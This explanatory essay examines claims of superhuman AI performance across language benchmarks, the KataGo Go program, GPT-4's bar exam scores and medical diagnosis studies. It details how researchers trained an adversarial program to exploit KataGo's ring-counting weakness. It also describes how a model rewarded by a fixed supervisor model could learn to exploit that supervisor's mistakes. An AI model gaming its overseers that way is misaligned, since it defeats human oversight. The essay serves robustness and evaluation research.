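Sam Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University, helped create GLUE because he wanted measurable evidence of real reading comprehension, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*. Its nine tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE became a general marker of the field's progress.

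Much of that progress came from BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018. BERT first learned to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. Researchers then *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it further on examples of each task.

GLUE had no human score covering all nine tasks until May 2019. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowd workers 20 practice examples per task, had them label up to 500 test items, and took the majority vote of five workers. People scored 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for the best system at the time. By early July the best system had reached 88.4.

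Nangia and Bowman called their human score conservative, with good reason. In one task, people judged whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. They agreed with the official label 80.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for BERT. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman could not work out clear instructions that matched the labels. When they retrained BERT on only 500 pairs, its accuracy fell to 75.4%. Its original lead probably came largely from learning how Quora labelled duplicates.

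The choice of people mattered too. On the grammar task, crowd workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study scored 71.3.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks. People initially outscored the best model 89.8 to 71.5, partly because the team had rejected candidate tasks on which BERT already matched or came close to the human score. One was a paraphrase test on which BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. The team expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close. Twenty months later, Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3, above the human score.

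### How five votes became a human score

One of SuperGLUE's tasks, BoolQ, pairs a Wikipedia passage with a yes-or-no question that someone typed into Google. For example, a passage about Barq's root beer comes with a question about whether it is a Pepsi product. Wang and colleagues produced the human score in six steps:

1. They hired crowd workers at an average of $23.75 an hour and let them practise on up to 30 examples, checking their answers as they went.
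2. They kept the workers who completed at least five examples and did at least as well as the median worker.
3. They drew 100 questions at random from the 3,245 in the test and collected five workers' answers to each.
4. They took the majority answer. If four workers said that Barq's was not a Pepsi product and one said it was, the human answer was no.
5. They compared the majority answers with the official ones. The two agreed on 89 of 100 questions, which gave a human score of 89.0%.
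6. They averaged this with the human scores on the other seven tasks to get 89.8.

The 89% is the score of a five-person panel whose members had passed a screening test. The score might be lower for a typical person working alone and higher for a careful reader with more time.

The human score is also imprecise, because with only 100 questions its standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. The best of the leading systems in 2023 scored 92.4% on BoolQ, only slightly more than one standard error above people. DeBERTa's lead on the whole benchmark was half a point, averaged over eight tasks, so it would have disappeared if people had scored four points higher on any one task.

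### The 2023 audit

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, by Simone Tedeschi and eleven colleagues, examined how researchers had obtained these human scores. By then the best systems had beaten people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, which include two diagnostic tests that do not affect the overall score.

One of those six wins, on a diagnostic for gender bias, means very little. The diagnostic measures how often a system gives the same answer after a pronoun changes from "he" to "she". People scored 99.3 and a system called Vega v2 scored 100, but a system that gives the same answer to every question would also score 100, as Wang and colleagues had warned. On the other diagnostic, where blind guessing scores about 0, Vega v2 scored −0.4. The other five wins were on the eight tasks that count toward the benchmark's overall score.

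The conditions for people varied widely between tasks. The table shows the five tasks that systems won.

| Task | Share of test items that people answered | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3% | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB (whether a speaker believes a claim) | 40% | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 17% | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
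| MultiRC (which answers about a text are correct) | 100% | Unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news stories) | 100% | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the poor human scores. The two largest machine leads were on ReCoRD, where people were paid least, and MultiRC, where the pay is unknown. Small samples cannot explain these leads, because people answered every test item on both tasks. But nobody tested whether the same people would have scored higher if paid more.

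The tasks also differed in how they combined people's answers. Most used a majority vote, but WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, used the average of individual scores. People scored 80% on WiC and still beat every system. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters, so the human lead on WiC might have been larger if it had been scored that way.

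Some of the official answers were wrong. In a MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct but "The object's mass" is labeled incorrect. Another question is about how old an art collector was when he died, which the text gives as 81. "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled correct, but "81" is labeled incorrect. Careful reading would not help a person with these questions, but a system may do better by learning the same quirks from its training examples, as with ImageNet.

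Tedeschi and colleagues also asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen to answer six WiC items. The majority agreed with the official answer on only three, no better than chance. This shows that some items are debatable, but not how many, because the team had already identified at least three of the six as problematic. The team's search for errors similarly concentrated on tasks with suspiciously low human scores, so it gives no overall error rate.

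Some flaws favored the humans instead. Majority votes and screening tests probably raised the human scores above those of a typical person. The paper concludes that there was "no real evidence" that the language models of the time had superhuman performance. It adds that, without results from properly designed tests, nobody could claim that people were still better either.

### An experiment on human test conditions

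The audit identified conditions that could have changed human scores but did not vary them experimentally. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied such conditions for questions about images. They first reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks made up of such questions. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

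Kang and colleagues then tested 153 participants on 960 questions from ten sets of benchmark items, usually giving them two possible answers. They varied how long each image appeared and whether participants knew the question beforehand.

| Condition | Image | Question | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
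| Free viewing | As long as the person wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as the person wanted | Before and after | 81.0% |

The team also tested 20 AI models on the same questions. Thirteen scored higher than people who glimpsed the image, but only six scored higher than people doing a guided search. The other seven went from above human to below human, even though their answers and the questions stayed the same. Every question appeared in every condition, so easier questions cannot explain the difference. In the ImageNet contest, the human figure came from one main annotator, and nobody could tell how much it depended on the testing conditions.

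The results also show why 81.0% is not the limit of human ability. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored 60.6% under guided search, while the benchmark's creators had reported 98.95%. The gap is probably due to both the different formats and screen size, since participants in the experiment could not zoom in. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% overall, well above 81.0%, but some of its lead may come from details that people could not see on the screen.

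### Statistical cues

Even if the human baseline is fair, a machine that beats it may not have used the skill the test is meant to measure. It can sometimes find the right answer from *statistical cues*, patterns in the wording that happen to go with correct answers.

Some language tests use paired questions that their designers hoped a system could answer only if it had knowledge of everyday objects. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, give this example: "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big." A reader has to decide what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone does not determine the answer.

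Many other tests did contain useful cues. In an experiment that the 2023 audit cites, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019) examined a test of reasoning about arguments. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the system has to choose the assumption that connects them. One example looks like this:

- **Claim:** Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Reason:** People can choose not to use Google.
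- **Possible assumptions:** Other search engines don't redirect to Google, or all other search engines redirect to Google.

On a test that asked which of two assumptions connected a reason to a claim, BERT's best score was 77%, close to the 80% that untrained people achieved. But when Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, it still scored up to 71%. Words such as "not" appeared more often in correct assumptions than in incorrect ones.

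They then added a copy of each question with the opposite claim. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the second assumption becomes the correct one. Each assumption was now correct once and incorrect once, so its wording alone could not reveal the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, about the same as guessing, because its near-human result had come from the cues.

SuperGLUE has different tasks, so this does not prove that systems passed it in the same way. But Tedeschi and colleagues found a similar pattern in CB, one of the SuperGLUE tasks. A claim that repeated a phrase from the text was usually true, unless words such as "I don't think" came before the phrase.

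Researchers can check for such shortcuts by removing information that should be necessary to answer correctly. When Kang and colleagues withheld the images from their 20 models, accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models' high scores therefore depended mainly on the images.

### MMLU and models without task-specific training

Defenders of the machine results can reply that later models no longer need thousands of examples from each test. A general language model can often answer from instructions alone or from a few examples in its prompt, so it has much less opportunity to learn the quirks of one test's labels.

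This reply was still weak in early 2023. The audit reports ChatGPT's scores on five SuperGLUE tasks without task-specific training, and all five were below the human scores. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, ChatGPT scored 58% and people scored 100%.

MMLU, released in September 2020, is a multiple-choice test designed for language models. Its 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. It estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, although no group of experts took the test.

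The benchmark's creators estimated the expert figure from results on the real exams that supplied some of the questions. For the professional medicine questions, they used about 87%, the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile on the US medical licensing exam. They did the same for other exams where they could find the data, made an educated guess where they could not, and combined the results.

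The 89.8% expert score is therefore that of a hypothetical person, or of a team with a different specialist for every subject. It has no sample size, so nobody can calculate its standard error. Even so, Google announced in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra model, with 90.0%, was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. That was 0.2 percentage points above a figure that was partly guesswork. Gemini Ultra needed 32 attempts at each question to reach 90.0%, and scored 83.7% under the more usual method of giving one answer after seeing five examples.

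General models have since improved a great deal. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% on the image questions without training on that particular test. Results like this settle one part of the dispute, because high scores no longer depend on fine-tuning a separate system for each benchmark. Wrong labels and poor human baselines remain problems, and the scores could still reflect contamination.

Evidence about the pace of progress does not depend on human baselines, because it compares models only with earlier models or with forecasts. In 2021, forecasters expected the best model to score 63.4% on MMLU by June 2023. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that DeepMind's *Chinchilla* scored 67.6% in March 2022, 15 months earlier, when given five examples per subject. For people worried that AI was advancing faster than society could prepare for it, this was better evidence than a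 narrow win over crowd workers.

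## Defeats of superhuman Go programs, 2022–2024

By 2022, the best Go programs were far stronger than any professional, and their lead over people was much clearer than that of language systems on their tests. Late that year, researchers from the nonprofit FAR.AI and several universities built a program that loses to amateurs but beat one of the strongest Go programs in almost every game. People then learned to beat that Go program too.

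### Training a program to beat KataGo

The target was KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019. It learns and searches much as AlphaZero does. Users set the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that at 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

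They trained a second program, the attacker, as follows:

1. The attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, meaning one that did not learn from the games.
2. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves as itself.
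4. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it could make only legal moves.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. KataGo passed when it seemed far ahead, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules used for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, even doomed ones, so it lost. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a very different attacker, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

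### The weakness

A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it (the group's *liberties*). The new attacker begins by placing a small, apparently doomed group in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker then captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

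In one game the team analyzed, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Wu suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from each point to its neighbors. This works for ordinary groups, but in a ring the information can travel all the way around, and the network may count the same liberties again. Suppose KataGo's ring has four liberties and the stones surrounding it have six. KataGo needs to defend at once, or it will lose the race to capture. If it counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets eight against six and evaluates the ring as safe.

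In a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu wrote that he was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. He estimated that such a simple method would give the correct answer in over 99.9% of cases, so training had put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Wang and colleagues found some support for the explanation. When they changed the color of a single stone to break a ring, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, although the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same.

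### Results against programs, and by people

The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the version without the patch. At ten million visits, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested, which were taken from games it had lost at a million visits.

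The attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. A person could apply the same plan more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a customized KataGo that the team did not control, which was the top-ranked program on the Go server KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

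### Why strength in Go is not a single ordering

The attacker itself plays badly. After more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A researcher who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

No ranking of players from strongest to weakest fits these results. The attacker beats KataGo, which ranks above the best professionals, who rank far above amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker. Results that form a cycle like this are called *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors.

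Elo ratings cannot represent such a circle. A score of 97.3% would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, which would imply that an amateur had practically no chance against the attacker. Some earlier research suggested that games like Go become less circular as players get stronger, which would have made ratings at KataGo's level more trustworthy. The KataGo project now includes varied networks in its rating games to avoid "rock-paper-scissors" effects.

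The post that Wu commented on argued that Go programs were probably not superhuman, because humans had beaten them. Whether they are superhuman depends on which opponents count. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best living player. Its worst-case performance is very poor, because it loses to a program that beginners can beat. Ratings based on ordinary games don't reveal this weakness.

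### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, which he had picked and edited by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win a game when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing power as before, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

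For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo. One of them won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, but 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, and the team then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

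Researchers also tried two more ambitious repairs. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. The final KataGo rarely lost to any attacker it had trained against, but a new attacker still beat it.

In the other, they built a program with a *transformer*, a type of network in which every point on the board can draw information directly from every other. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks, which pass information between neighboring points, might be the cause. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

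| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any ring training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers and the amount of search differ between rows, so the rows do not measure how well KataGo's defenses improved from year to year. The rise from 47% to 65%, for example, may have occurred only because the second attacker trained for longer. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 version would take more than four times as much computing power as the original attack. The repairs therefore made KataGo harder to beat, but attackers could still beat it.

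KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. An attack that leads it to give away two stones for no good reason won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had raised the question of whether KataGo had one or two fixable bugs or an endless supply. The later attacks suggest something in between. Most were variations on the ring, but there were so many that training on some did not protect KataGo from the rest.

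In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reported partial progress with a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that started with a ring already on the board, the original attacker's success rate was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the combined one. However, they did not train a new attacker against their network, and every earlier repair had failed that test.

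KataGo began switching its self-play to transformers in August 2026. The KataGo project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but does not say that they resist ring attacks. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now judged the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knew how to make a network reliable across all such positions, whereas people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

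### Does this make superhuman AI less frightening?

Lee Sedol was wrong to call AI an entity that cannot be defeated. The Go results show that a weaker player can beat a much stronger one, because even a very strong system can have a weakness that ordinary people can exploit. But the results offer little comfort about systems that could do serious harm, for several reasons.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for three years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Finding the ring attack took about six years of computation on a single graphics processor, and the attacker could lose thousands of practice games without consequence. If a dangerous system controlled a power grid, people might not get a second attempt at defeating it.

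KataGo also stayed the same while the attacker practised against it, and it could only place stones or pass. A system that learned from each attempt would be harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program during an attack, but they did not test this.

People may not need a copy of the exact system to find a way to beat it, however. Pelrine had no access to the inner workings of the KGS program, and other players beat FineArt, whose code is secret. They could use a plan learned from games against KataGo because the programs shared a weakness. How much this would help against a dangerous AI system depends on whether people had a similar system to study and whether it failed in the same way.

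Finally, a system can cause harm without being unbeatable. For example, a hacking program with a serious blind spot could still break into thousands of computers before anyone found the blind spot. The person who discovers a weakness may also be a criminal who wants to misuse the system rather than stop it.

### Can a superhuman system be trusted with critical tasks?

Wang and colleagues instead concluded that better average performance does not necessarily make a system reliable, and that similar failures in financial trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous. The Go evidence strongly supports the first claim, since one clear counterexample is enough to show that high average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance.

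An average winning rate can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose KataGo loses every game with a large ring, but only one ordinary game in 10,000 has one. The rings would lower its winning rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But an attacker who can produce a ring in nearly every game would win nearly every time. Even without an attacker, rare failures matter if a system handles millions of cases or if one mistake could be catastrophic.

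An AI supervisor may face such an opponent even if nobody intends to attack it. If developers train one model by rewarding it whenever a second, fixed model approves its work, the first can try many answers and learn which ones win approval, much as the attacker learned which moves beat KataGo. It may then exploit the supervisor's mistakes instead of doing better work. This risk is smaller if the supervisor changes or if its verdicts do not affect training.

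Relying on a superhuman system may still be reasonable despite these defeats, because human supervisors make mistakes too. The decision depends on how often the system and its supervisors each fail, how much harm those failures do, and whether another check would catch them. Two checks are most useful when they have different weaknesses. For example, a second Go program might have missed the same danger as KataGo, while a human beginner could have seen it.

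Language models also have exploitable weaknesses, though not necessarily the same one. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, notes that adding a distracting sentence can mislead language systems, much as tiny changes to a picture can mislead image classifiers. But if self-play caused the ring weakness, it reveals little about models that learn mainly from human writing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

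There are also reasons to expect language models to be harder to protect than Go programs. A Go program faces at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, and resisting attacks never conflicts with its goal of winning. A language model has to handle almost any text, and it becomes less useful if it refuses everything suspicious. However, a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for repeated attacks, block the people behind them and update the model, none of which KataGo could do during a game. The Go experiments did not test these defenses, so they cannot show how well a closely monitored language model would resist attacks.

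## GPT-4's exam results and the calls for a pause, 2023

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 along with its scores on 34 tests, mostly exams for entering a university or profession. Its best-known result was a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, which US law graduates usually have to pass to practice. Exam candidates have prepared and want to do well, so in some ways they are a better human baseline than the crowd workers used for SQuAD and SuperGLUE. But a percentile depends on which candidates are included, and an exam written for people may measure something different in a machine.

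Eight days later, an open letter that cited OpenAI's report called for a pause in training more powerful systems.

### The exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company tested the model on questions from publicly available exam materials, with separate prompts for multiple-choice and written answers. OpenAI chose the format using one set of exams and reported results on others. It then combined the parts of each exam using published scoring rules and estimated what share of human candidates had done worse than GPT-4. It did not train the model for particular exams.

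| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate school admission | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC, for high-school students | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
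| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest, 2022 | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

The results were very uneven. The AMC 10 has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a correct answer, so someone who guessed every time would average 30 points, which is what GPT-4 scored. It scored 60 on the AMC 12, which is meant for older students.

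OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on most of the exams but was less capable than people in many real-world situations. News coverage focused on the bar exam.

### Which candidates?

The Uniform Bar Exam has two halves, each worth 200 points. One has 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other has six essays and two practical tasks for which candidates receive the documents they need. GPT-4 scored about 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

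Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure. OpenAI cited none for it, and the organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The closest match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters also do much worse than first-time candidates, with pass rates of 35% and 62% respectively in Illinois in February 2023. The chart therefore compared GPT-4 with an unusually weak group. On the latest available chart for July, its score was at about the 68th percentile.

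About 23% of July candidates are repeaters too. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only, Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. Official data implied a mean of 287.6, and he worked out the spread from the share of people who fail:

standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) / z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with the same share of people below it. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which corresponds to the 62nd percentile.

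To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270, the most common pass mark. This excluded the bottom 31 of every 100 first-time candidates. GPT-4 outscored 62 of every 100, including those 31, so it outscored 31 of the 69 who remained, or about 45%.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
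| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's summary puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, instead of the 45th, but his table lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300. Either way, GPT-4 was near the middle of newly qualified lawyers, with strong multiple-choice answers and weak writing.

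Martínez's estimate that GPT-4 scored in the 15th percentile for writing is probably slightly too low, because it excludes everyone with a writing score below 135, and some people pass with less by doing well on multiple choice. GPT-4's writing score is also uncertain, since its graders did not follow the official procedure. The multiple-choice result is more reliable. Martínez ran that half of the exam 50 times and got an average of 75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% in the original experiment.

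The researchers who first ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Much of the disagreement is about which test-takers to compare GPT-4 with, and the right group depends on the question. The February candidates aren't needed to judge whether GPT-4 passed, because 298 is a passing score whatever its percentile. They are also the wrong group for a comparison with lawyers, for which Martínez recommended using people who pass the exam, as Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports.

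Test conditions differed as well. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that people have 12 hours for the exam, while GPT-4 took six minutes. People also have to work from memory. Martínez argued that GPT-4 effectively took an open-book exam, because its weights hold so much of its training text. This is debatable, since human candidates also draw on what they have read, though none could have read nearly as much.

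GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is still very large under any of these baselines. Among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile, so GPT-4 gained 60 percentile points, compared with 80 by OpenAI's figures.

### What the contamination checks could find

A minority of the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI therefore scored each exam twice, once in full and once without the questions it had found there, and reported the lower score. To find these questions, it stripped out spaces and symbols, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and searched the training data for exact matches. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three strings matched.

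This method is good at catching near-exact copies. If a 600-character question appears on a website with one five-letter name changed, each of the three 50-character strings has about a 10% chance of including part of the name, so the chance that all three fail to match is about 0.1%. But the search would miss a translation, or a rewording that left no stretch of 50 characters unchanged. Outsiders could not run a better search, because OpenAI did not release the training data.

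In March 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew attention to a test of GPT-4 by the engineer Horace He. GPT-4 had solved all ten of the easy Codeforces programming problems he chose from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 had memorized solutions to the older problems.

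OpenAI disclosed two other overlaps. It had deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the practice set for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. It had also accidentally trained the model on portions of a benchmark called BIG-bench, and left that benchmark out of its results.

### Do exams predict practice?

Even a clean score compared with the right people would not show that GPT-4 could work as a lawyer. The objection has five steps:

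1. An exam covers only a small part of a job. The Uniform Bar Exam tests general law instead of the law of any one state, and lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions for a living.
2. Examiners rely on correlations among people to judge the rest. Someone who knows enough law to pass can usually also follow a client's story and keep track of a case for months.
3. These correlations have causes, such as years of law school and the abilities that nearly all adults share.
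4. A language model learned to answer the questions in another way, so those causes may be missing.
5. A pass therefore does not show that the model can do the rest of the job, unless someone tests it.

Suppose that 70 of 100 law graduates pass the bar exam, and that 63 of those 70 can draft a sound contract, compared with 6 of the 30 who fail. If we learn that a graduate passed, the chance that they can draft a sound contract rises from 69% to 90%. This calculation doesn't apply to a language model, because it works only for someone drawn from the same population.

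The first step is hard to dispute. The second is weaker than it looks because, as Martínez notes, the bar exam may be a poor guide to competence even in people. GPT-4's results support the fourth. It scored in the 99th percentile on a test of verbal reasoning but got 2 out of 5 in English literature, a mark that a person with such a high verbal score would rarely get.

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The bar exam does not measure this failing, and examiners have little reason to check for it, because people who know the law rarely invent precedents.

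The conclusion is that passing an exam is not enough to show that a model can do the job. Later research in medicine has partly answered whether models that pass can do it.

### Microsoft's simulated diagnosis study

By 2026, leading models had nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice medical tests. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, said such tests were unlike real life: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." KSL quoted him in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a report on a study his team published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft titled its own announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

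In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system or doctor starts with a short description of the case that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case report and answers each request. If the real patient never had a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. A second model rates the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

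Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who discuss what to do next. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly solved 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system got 80% and doctors 47%.

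The lead on the hard cases is far too large to be chance, since the standard error of the 83% is about 2 percentage points. But the doctors were generalists working alone, and in practice such cases usually go to specialists or teams. The typical cases are a fairer comparison for generalists, and MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on those. It outperformed individual general doctors in this simulation, but Microsoft did not test specialists or teams, so how it compares with a hospital team is unknown.

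Most of the ability came from the underlying language model. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian article *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the hard cases right. The simulated panel added about four percentage points and reduced the estimated cost per case by about $3,000. It made little difference on the emergency cases.

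Medical practice includes much that the simulation leaves out:

- **Getting the facts.** The gatekeeper answers from a written report that doctors had already put together. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or hide things, and someone has to examine them by hand.
- **Deciding whether anyone is ill.** Every journal case has a serious diagnosis waiting to be found. Many people who see a doctor have nothing serious, and the simulation gives little idea of how often the system would alarm them.
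- **Treatment.** A correct diagnosis helps only if the right care follows. The study did not measure patients' health afterward.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model diagnosed real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The model made diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. The patients had already received treatment, so its mistakes could not hurt them.

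HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors who are good at one are usually good at the other, so this is the kind of gap to expect if the objection is right.

People who use a capable model may also fail to benefit from it. In a randomized trial, Andrew Bean and other researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. Models from 2024 identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own, but participants who used those models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than participants without them. Those who used the models often left out important details or missed good suggestions.

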